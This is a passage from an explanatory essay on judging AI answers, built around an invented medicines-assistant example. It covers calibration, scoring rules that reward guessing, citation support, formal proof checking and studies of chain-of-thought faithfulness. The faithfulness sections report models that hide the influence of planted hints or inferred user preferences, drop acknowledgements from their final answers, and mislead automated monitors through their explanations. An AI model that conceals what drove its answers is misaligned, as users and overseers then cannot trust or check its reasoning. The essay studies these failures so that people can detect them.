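The results also depended on how the researchers asked for the models' confidence. When they requested a percentage instead of a decimal, all five models remained overconfident on MMLU-Pro, but the amount of overconfidence changed, by less than ten points for four of them. With one wording of a test about the tone of film reviews, Mistral 7B gave a usable number for only 0.2% of its answers. For token probabilities, counting only the permitted answers instead of using raw probabilities also changed the calibration error, by an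 average of 0.149.

The medicines assistant is far more accurate than these models were on MMLU-Pro, so gaps of 60 points would be surprising. But it has a smaller version of the same problem with rare drugs, where its accuracy falls and its confidence stays high.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

One explanation for overconfident answers is that tests reward them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

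A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, a guess earns on average

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Guessing is therefore worthwhile only when *p* is above 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Suppose the assistant has a 60% chance of correctly answering each of 40 of the medicines questions. The table compares the released version, which guesses on them, with a version that says "I don't know".

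| Version | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Points with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 480 | 20 | 0 | 96% | 420 |
| Abstains on the 40 | 456 | 4 | 40 | 91.2% | 444 |

A company that chose by accuracy would release the version that makes five times as many errors.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026) tested a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. This method is similar to semantic entropy but cruder, with only two samples per question. The rates below are calculated from the published scores, so rounding could change them by a point or two.

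| Model | Questions answered, without the check | Right when it answered | Questions answered, with the check | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 72% | 70% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 51% | 51% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 55% | 54% | 63% |

Two answers were clearly more likely to be right when they agreed, but many that agreed were still wrong, including one in four of GPT-5's.

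The check lowered ordinary accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, by 3 to 13 percentage points, because the models sometimes abstained when their first answer was right. The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question so that the models could take it into account. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. This included the case with no penalty, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

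The models in the same experiment were overconfident. They abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but not often enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

The arithmetic shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not how much of a model's overconfidence comes from them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument but also lists other causes, such as training on human ratings that reward confident replies. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a limit to their remedy. Users rarely state a penalty for errors, so a model that abstains sensibly when test instructions include one may not do so in ordinary use.

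Higher accuracy hasn't removed the problem in newer models. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 set a record on the knowledge test AA-Omniscience with 57% accuracy, but that when it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times in ten. The site describes such results as structurally inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, says they are not, because a model can always abstain.

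### Choosing when to check an answer

How sure is sure enough depends on what an error costs. Suppose it costs *c* to check an answer with a pharmacist, and *C* to act on a wrong one. Acting without a check is cheaper on average when

(1 − *p*)*C* < *c*, or *p* > 1 − *c*/*C*

If wrongly answering "safe" is 100 times as bad as having to make a phone call, the confidence threshold is 99%. For drugs that could cause dangerous bleeding, the ratio is probably much higher.

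The company could use this threshold as follows.

1. Ask the assistant for its confidence in the test exactly as the product does. A number from a follow-up question may differ from one that the assistant includes in its answer.
2. Collect marked answers to questions like those users ask, with enough in each important group. For each group, find the lowest confidence above which the error rate is acceptable, using the upper end of its interval.
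3. Try that cut-off on new questions. If evaluators test many cut-offs on one set of answers and keep the best, its error rate will look lower than it really is.
4. Show users the answers above the cut-off, and withhold the rest or send them to a pharmacist.
5. Repeat the measurements when the model, its instructions or the users change.

If the threshold is 99%, the assistant's 95% confidence figure is not good enough, because only 98% of the answers with that figure were right. Of the 380 answers about common drugs, 99.5% were right, but the interval runs from 98.1% to 99.9%, so the test hasn't shown that they meet the threshold. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 such answers with no errors to lower the upper limit on the error rate to 1%.

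A question's topic may be a better guide than the system's confidence to which answers need checking. If pharmacists reviewed the 100 answers given with 80% confidence, they would catch 12 of the 20 errors. If they instead reviewed the 50 answers about rare drugs, they would catch 16 errors with half the work. The company could send every rare-drug question to a pharmacist, then test whether confidence helps find errors among the remaining answers.

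The user with the two drugs has only the published 96% and the assistant's word that it is 95% sure. Without a record of how often the assistant is right when it says 95%, the user should give the 95% no extra weight. Asking the assistant whether it is sure would only produce another untested number. A record from common drugs wouldn't help with a rare one, and neither would a record in which confident and doubtful answers were right about equally often. The invented results for rare drugs show nearly that pattern, with 70% of answers right at the higher confidence level and 67% at the lower.

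## Whether the stated reasons support the answer

The assistant gave three reasons for calling the two drugs safe together: different liver enzymes break them down, neither drug slows the kidneys, and doctors often prescribe the pair. Whether reasons support an answer doesn't depend on whether they produced it.

| | The reasons produced the answer | The reasons did not produce the answer |
|---|---|---|
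| The reasons support the answer | The assistant finds a trial in which patients took both drugs at the user's doses without extra bleeding, and answers "safe" because of it | The assistant answers "safe" because the user wrote "These are fine together, aren't they?", then finds the same trial and cites it |
| The reasons do not support the answer | The assistant concludes "safe" from the different enzymes and overlooks that both drugs thin the blood | The assistant calls almost every pair safe, and adds the enzymes as an explanation afterwards |

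If a cited trial supports the assistant's answer, a user who reads the trial has good evidence for that answer whether or not the trial led the assistant to it, because what happened to the patients doesn't depend on how the assistant reached its answer. The user can check whether the trial supports the answer with only the answer's text and some outside sources. Finding out what produced the answer usually takes experiments on the model.

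### Checking the three reasons

1. Write out the conclusion and each premise as separate sentences. Put the doses and the patient's details into the conclusion.
2. Look up each premise in a source other than the assistant, such as the leaflets that come with the drugs.
3. Suppose that every premise is true, and try to describe a case in which the conclusion is still false. If that is easy, the premises are compatible with the answer but don't establish it.
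4. Write down what would have to be added for the conclusion to follow, and check the addition like any other premise.
5. Open each cited source and find the passage that backs the claim.

Suppose both drugs thin the blood and the user takes 300 mg of one a day. The premise that different enzymes break down the two drugs is true but irrelevant to the risk of bleeding. It also doesn't rule out that one drug raises the level of the other, because a drug can block an enzyme other than the one that breaks it down.

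The kidney premise is false, since one of the leaflets warns of reduced kidney function. That warning counts somewhat against the answer, because the other drug could build up in the blood if it leaves the body through the kidneys.

The assistant links to a prescribing guide to support its claim that doctors often prescribe the pair. The guide recommends the combination, but at 75 mg a day, which is a quarter of the user's dose.

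All three reasons also assume that the drugs can't harm the patient in any other way. The argument depends almost entirely on this assumption, which the assistant neither stated nor supported. A 300 mg dose may still be safe for this patient, but these reasons give the user no grounds for believing that it is.

Few medical reasons make a conclusion certain, so it helps to have a numerical version of step 3. It uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the reason would be true in the two cases:

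ratio = P(reason is true, given that the pair is safe) / P(reason is true, given that the pair is unsafe)

The new odds that a pair of drugs is safe are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of how often the stated reason is true for safe pairs to how often it is true for unsafe ones. If 80% of pairs are safe, the old odds are 4 to 1. If different enzymes break down the drugs in 60% of both safe and unsafe pairs, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If that is true for 60% of safe pairs and 50% of unsafe ones, the ratio is 1.2, and the chance that the pair is safe rises only from 80% to 83%. If a reassuring trial at the right doses exists for 36% of safe pairs and 2% of unsafe ones, the ratio is 18, and the chance rises from 80% to 98.6%.

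Reasons that read well still need to be checked for whether they support the answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam. Adding an irrelevant passage to the questions cut the share of correct answers from 62% to 49%, but the explanations stayed as coherent as before.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

A grader that compares only the verdict with the key would give the same 96% score whether the stated reasons were good for all 480 right answers or for none of them.

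To find out how often right answers come with bad reasoning, someone has to read the reasoning. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two annotators read more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models that are now old (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The questions covered logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. The annotators judged each chain separately, then discussed their disagreements and discarded any chains they couldn't agree on.

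They couldn't see inside the models, so they labelled the chains "faithful" or "unfaithful" based on flaws in the text, most often skipped steps and one-sided selection of evidence. They therefore probably measured something closer to support than to faithfulness.

| | No flaw found | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 189 | 204 | 52% |

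If the medicines assistant's correct answers had flawed reasoning at the same rate, about 112 of the 480 would have received full marks despite it.

The table also shows that reading the reasons helps predict whether an answer is right. Answers with no visible flaw in their reasoning were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% for answers with flawed reasoning. The assistant's answers about rare drugs are right 68% of the time. If flaws were equally informative for those answers, finding one would lower the chance of a right answer to 49%, and finding none would raise it to 77%. The true effect may be smaller, because people tend to look harder for a flaw when they know the answer is wrong.

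Higher scores didn't reliably come with better reasoning either. On algebra word problems, Qwen2.5 7B got 88.6% right and Llama 3.1 8B got 75.3%, but the annotators found flaws in 26% of Qwen's reasoning chains and 22% of Llama's. If the chains were spread evenly, there were only 70 or 80 per model and subject, so a four-point gap could easily be chance.

*GRACE* (2026) checks each step of a model's reasoning against a text the model was given. Of the chains with at least one step that departed from the text, 49.5% still reached the right answer. In some of these, the model used a memorised fact that happened to agree with the answer key. For example, a user might paste in a leaflet and ask what it says about kidney disease. The assistant might answer correctly from memory, but the leaflet would not support the answer, and if the manufacturer had just changed the advice, the answer from memory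 would be wrong. In other chains that reached the right answer, a later step corrected an earlier mistake. A reader can follow such a chain to its conclusion if the correction is written out.

A model's stated reasoning sometimes contains an error that the model later corrects without saying so. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction, and give the example of a triangle whose longest side changes from 16 cm to 13 cm without comment. The shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm, so a reader can repair the argument by calculating √(5² + 12²) = 13. The repaired argument fully supports the answer, but only because the reader supplied the missing step. Barez and colleagues class such reasoning as partially useful, because the answer is right but the reasoning that led to it may not be.

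This kind of repair is harder with medicines. Suppose the assistant writes that a drug stays in the blood for 36 hours, then recommends a gap between doses that makes sense only if the figure is 12. A careful reader can see the conflict but can't calculate which number is right. The recommendation has no support until the user looks it up.

### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

The company could mark the assistant's reasons as well as its verdicts. Having pharmacists read 500 explanations is expensive, so the company would probably use an AI grader. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such graders notice bad reasoning behind a right answer.

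Researchers took correct solutions to mathematics problems and introduced a flaw into each without changing the final answer. They omitted a fact that the problem needs, shuffled the order of the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine models, from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. The researchers also gave the task to 195 people in the US.

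| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Give full marks to a sound solution | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Mark down a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Mark down a flawed solution with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

The lowest score in the last row is o1's and the highest is Claude Fable 5's. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because the people graded only school-level problems while the models also graded harder competition problems. Because the researchers planted the flaws, the figures measure how good the graders are, not how often models reason badly.

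The models' written reasoning suggests why they missed so much. Many solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched, and passed over the flawed step or made up a justification for it. In open-weight models, the researchers replaced the internal activations caused by a right answer with those caused by a wrong one, and many of the grades changed. So the right answer itself was making the reasoning look better to the models.

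Some of the misses are arguable, though. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The planted solution gives the answer, 20, amid invented jargon such as a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. Sun and colleagues count those marks as a failure because the solution gives 20 without deriving it. But the solution also shows that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, which is a valid way to check the answer. Disagreement about what counts as a flaw may explain part of the models' low scores.

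Deleted steps were the hardest flaw to catch. All the models did poorly on them, and people did little better than chance. This weakens step 4 of the user's check, because the premise that nothing else about the two drugs could cause harm is also a missing step. A user who doesn't know what might be missing can ask a pharmacist, "What else could go wrong with these two?"

Before relying on an AI grader, the company could test it the way Sun and colleagues did. It could take 50 right answers from the test, replace their reasons with irrelevant ones such as the enzymes, and count how many the grader passes. An explanation can also distract a grader from what a model did. One automated reviewer at Anthropic flagged about 1% of a model's actions when it could read the model's explanation and about 50% when it couldn't, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

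### Whether the cited source backs the claim

When an answer cites a source, a working link to a page about the right drugs is weak evidence that the page backs the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports in answer to 130 research questions. For each claim, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether it backed the specific facts. The table shows five of the models, chosen to cover the range among the commercial ones.

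| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page backs the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

If an answer depends on three cited claims, and each independently has a 77% chance of being supported, all three will be supported only 46% of the time. If each has a 48% chance, that falls to 11%.

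When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims with real backing fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. A long report with dozens of links may therefore need more checking per claim than a short answer with two.

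These percentages probably make the citations look worse than they are. A model judged the claims, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. It counted a claim as unsupported if the cited page left the matter uncertain. The method also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation may not have been meant to cover. A claim can also be true even if the cited page doesn't support it.

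Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one in which citation accuracy ran from 78% to 94%, and another in which the best system reached 65% for citation quality. Because results depend so much on the questions and the marking rule, no published rate can replace opening the link. The same paper separates sources that don't exist from sources that exist but don't support the claim. A user can detect a nonexistent source in seconds but has to read the page to find out whether a real one supports the claim.

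A cited page may support the claim but also include something that changes its meaning. Anthropic tells Claude users to look at the cited pages because they may include important context that the answer leaves out. In the medicines case, the prescribing guide confirms that doctors combine the drugs, but the 75 mg limit might be in the next sentence. Developers have begun to automate part of this checking. A review feature in one of Anthropic's products looks for citations that don't support their claims, and for results that the model reports as computed when no computation was run. Users who rely on such a feature still need to know how often it misses a bad citation.

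### A proof that a computer can check

In mathematics, the support for an answer can sometimes be checked completely. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a fairly small program called a kernel accepts or rejects each step.

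On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

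The certification answers four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post written eight days before the proof appeared.

1. Is the formal statement the right one? The proof uses the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described that statement more than a year earlier, so nobody wrote it to suit this proof.
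2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 modules without an error.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the proof with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. Sutherland also confirmed that it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

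These questions address the same things as the user's check on the two drugs. The axioms are the premises, the kernel checks every inference, and a missing premise would make the proof fail. Anyone relying on the proof still has to trust the checker and the formal statement.

The checker could have a fault, and Xena mentions that Lean had such a bug, so it matters that people wrote the other checkers separately, in different programming languages. Two of them also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. The communities ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof with no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the 17 million lines could interfere.

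A person has to check that the formal statement means what was intended. Xena gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement and would reject only an attempted proof.

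A more common problem is that the stated reasons prove something other than the answer. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers settles a question about commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the paper's main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did. Citing the prescribing guide is misleading in the same way when the guide supports a true claim about 75 mg and the user needs one about 300 mg.

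Once we know that the theorem is stated correctly and the checker works, Claude's average score on mathematics tests has no bearing on whether this proof is right. Even if a model failed 999 times out of 1,000, the one proof that passed would deserve the same confidence, because the checker rejects the failures. Pass@k is the useful measure in this situation. The proof can also be right without reflecting how the model found the result, and before anyone understands it. The Lean and Mathlib communities were certain that this proof was correct while still looking forward to explanations of its ideas.

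A proof checker would help the medicines user much less. If someone wrote the argument about the two drugs in Lean, Lean would reject it until it included the premise that nothing else about the pair can cause harm. Lean would then accept the argument whether or not that premise was true. Mathematicians can start from agreed axioms, but the premises about these drugs have to come from studies of people who took them.

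## Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

If the user has read a trial showing that the two drugs are safe together, how the assistant reached its answer hardly matters for this pair, but it does matter for the next question. If the assistant answered "safe" because of the trial, it should be more cautious about a pair that nobody has tested. If it answered "safe" because the user wrote "These are fine together, aren't they?", it will probably call the next pair safe too and give other reasons. In that case, a user who believes the stated reasons will wrongly predict how the assistant answers slightly different questions.

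### Conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues set four conditions. The examples are for the medicines assistant.

| Condition | What it requires | How the assistant's explanation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a stated step can change the answer | The assistant would answer "safe" even if it had written that one enzyme breaks down both drugs |
| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the stated reasoning | The leading question settled the answer, and the enzymes came afterwards |
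| Completeness | The explanation includes every critical cause of the answer | The enzymes mattered, but so did the leading question, which the assistant doesn't mention |
| Soundness | The reasoning meets proper standards, such as those of logic | The assistant infers "no risk of bleeding" from "different enzymes" |

Completeness requires an account of the factors that mattered, not of every internal computation. Soundness fits less well with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues say it isn't strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. The first claim seems right, because an assistant that inferred "safe" from the enzymes and said so has faithfully reported a bad argument.

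Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, express similar conditions as formulas. A prompt *P* leads to written reasoning *C* and then to an answer *A*. In faithful reasoning, anything in the prompt that matters to the answer reaches it through the reasoning. In unfaithful reasoning, there is a shortcut from *P* to *A*. They ask for three properties:

Sufficiency: *H*(*A* | *C*) is low

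Completeness: *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0

Necessity: changing *C* changes *A*

*H*(*A* | *C*) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has read only the reasoning. It is an entropy, like the semantic entropy described earlier. The second quantity is how much that uncertainty falls when the reader also sees the prompt:

*I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) = *H*(*A* | *C*) − *H*(*A* | *P*, *C*)

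If the reasoning leaves "safe" and "unsafe" equally likely, the entropy of the answer is 0.69. If adding the prompt then makes the answer certain, the entropy falls to 0 and *I* is 0.69, which means the reasoning omits whatever determined the answer.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. An assistant that calls every pair of drugs safe is trivially complete, because nothing in the prompt changes its answer. Reasoning that ends in a clear verdict is sufficient, even if the model's verdict was fixed before it wrote any of the reasoning.

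With access to a model's internals, researchers can estimate completeness by blocking the prompt while the model computes its answer, and necessity by blocking the reasoning instead. Suppose the assistant gives "safe" a probability of 95% normally, 60% with only its reasoning available, and 94% with only the prompt available. The drop to 60% is a sign of a shortcut, and the 94% shows that the answer hardly depended on the reasoning.

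These measurements are still rough. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to AI judges, one model acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and the other 54.3%. The necessity test that hides the reasoning ranked the two models in the wrong order. Measures based on entropy, and on how sensitive the answer is to each token, ranked them correctly, but agreement on two models is weak validation.

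### Planted hints

Most evidence about faithfulness comes from a simpler experiment. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues summarise, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Developers have since replaced both models several times.

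In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and more explicit hints. A hint in the prompt changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of that variation. The rate also depended heavily on the type of hint.

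| Hint in the prompt | Cases in which the model acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to mention the hints closest to what ordinary users write, which were appeals to an expert or to the assistant's own earlier answer.

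The rise from 39% to 69.7% does not show progress. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in the new study, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, different marking and possible updates to the model. Marking alone can change the result greatly. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3% of the hints according to one AI judge, but 98.9% according to a second procedure that searched for key phrases before consulting other judges.

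The final answer mentions the hint less often than the reasoning before it, so someone who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. The prompt may also explain part of the gap, since it asked the model to select one option, and a short reply has little room for anything else.

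Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They gave the models information about the user's preferences, such as political views, instead of hinting at an answer. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as an email search. Sometimes a plain summary stated the preference, and sometimes the model had to infer it from raw emails or notes.

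When an answer matched the user's preference, all 15 models were less likely to have written that they were tailoring it if the preference came from a tool or had to be inferred than if the user stated it in a message. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. A medicines assistant with access to a user's email might therefore read that the user hopes to stay on both drugs, lean towards answering "safe" as a result, and never mention it.

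Gema and colleagues did not establish that the preference caused each matching answer. Every scenario came with two opposite preferences, and only about half of the answers followed the one supplied. Some answers probably matched by chance, so the model had no influence to disclose. The absolute rates may therefore make the models look worse than they are. The comparison between messages and tools is more reliable because the wording was identical, but it could also mislead if information from tools influenced the answers less.

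Both studies used open-weight models, so their rates may not apply to the leading commercial models of late 2026.

### Reversed questions

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might explain its answers more accurately when the prompt isn't designed to mislead it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers "yes" to both, or "no" to both, contradicts itself.

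In one pair, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. The model correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. Its stated reason was that the river is in India and the salt flat in Argentina, so the river is further north. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In the published example, its explanation was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, but the first depends on a comparison that the second treats as nearly meaningless.

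The study covered 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten answers to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on that whole group of questions, and the errors were in the same direction. By this strict standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

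Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost perfectly on reversed questions but acknowledged only a quarter of planted hints. The tests measure different failures, so a model that rarely leans towards "yes" can still fail to mention a professor's opinion that changed its answer.

Some contradictions may also arise when the stated reasons did produce both answers, because rewording a question can lead the model to recall different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain every contradiction, because they could partly predict a model's lean toward one answer from its internal activations before the reasoning began, though they call this evidence preliminary. Either way, a user can't predict one answer from the reasons given for the other.

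### Altered steps

Researchers can also change the reasoning itself. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. For the medicines assistant, researchers could change "different enzymes break down the two drugs" to "the same enzyme breaks down both" and see whether it still concludes "safe".

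Their main experiment produced 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter model. The corrupted step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), 22.3% on knowledge questions (MMLU) and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). This suggests that the model could do without its written steps on easy questions and relied on them more for hard ones.

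But the researchers had altered the mathematics questions differently from the others. On GSM8K they changed a number or an operator, and on the other two sets they inserted false statements in words. The model might be better at ignoring wrong numbers than false statements, so Jia and Mu ran the missing combinations of question set and alteration. The table shows how often the altered step led to a wrong answer.

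| | Grade-school mathematics | Hard multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of alteration caused more errors on the harder task. In a statistical model of all the data, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of alteration. This understates the importance of the type. On hard arithmetic, a changed number misled the model more than three times as often as a false statement, but on two other computational tasks it misled the model slightly less often than a false statement did. A wrong number seems to cause the most errors when the model is actually calculating with it.

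The best evidence comes from within MMLU, where every question has four options and the same types of alteration were used throughout. The error rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. The exact figures for the hard tasks are less certain. Human annotators checked a random sample and found rates of 0% for GSM8K, 15% for MMLU and 24% for BIG-Bench Hard. The order is the same, but these rates suggest that 40.9% is too high.

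Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with error rates of 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, trained specifically to reason, did not show this pattern, perhaps because that training had taught it to check its steps. Its error rates were 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu did not test any model close in size to today's leading ones.

A wrong answer in this experiment is good evidence that the written text influenced the model. A right answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the altered step, or it may have read it and spotted the mistake, in which case it was using its reasoning. Jia and Mu tried to separate these cases with an AI judge, but the share it classed as "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions.

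### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint experiments overstate the problem. A model performs many computations at once, and a short explanation has to leave most of them out. An explanation that doesn't mention a hint may therefore be incomplete without being false.

One test of this measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. Let *p*(prompt, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer, given a prompt and a reasoning text. The reasoning text is either the original or what the model wrote after seeing the hint.

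Direct effect = *p*(hint, original reasoning) − *p*(no hint, original reasoning)

Indirect effect = *p*(no hint, hinted reasoning) − *p*(no hint, original reasoning)

Suppose the assistant gives "safe" a probability of 30% with a neutral question and its original reasoning. Adding the leading question "These are fine together, aren't they?" while keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 45%, a direct effect of 15 percentage points. Keeping the neutral question but substituting the reasoning the assistant wrote after the leading one raises it from 30% to 65%, an indirect effect of 35 points. In this case, the leading question affects the answer mostly through the written reasoning, even if that reasoning never mentions the leading question.

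Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects of this kind in three small models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the effect was clearly above zero for every model and dataset, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. So the reasoning helped produce the answer rather than only justifying one the model had already chosen.

Their other main argument is weaker. They sampled many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this reached about 90% with 16 explanations. They take the steady rise as a sign that the model had left things out only for lack of space. But the chance of at least one mention rises with *k* anyway. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 of them would give 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 90%. A user who gets one explanation would still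 have an 87% chance of seeing no mention of the hint. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra explanations barely raised the chance of a mention in these small models.

The researchers' AI judge was also unreliable, finding only 31% of the explanations that mentioned a hint. Two of their other faithfulness tests gave the same results when they removed every explanation containing words from the hint, which is somewhat reassuring.

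Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing to mention a hint is different from giving reasoning that played no part in the answer, and that many reports confuse the two. But the omission is still a serious problem for predicting the next answer. If the leading question makes the assistant list only reassuring facts, and those facts lead it to answer "safe", its reasoning did cause the answer, but the user can't tell that a neutral question would have led to a different list. A hint that reverses an answer is also a critical cause by any sensible standard, so an explanation that leaves it out fails the completeness condition.

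### When the model needs its reasoning

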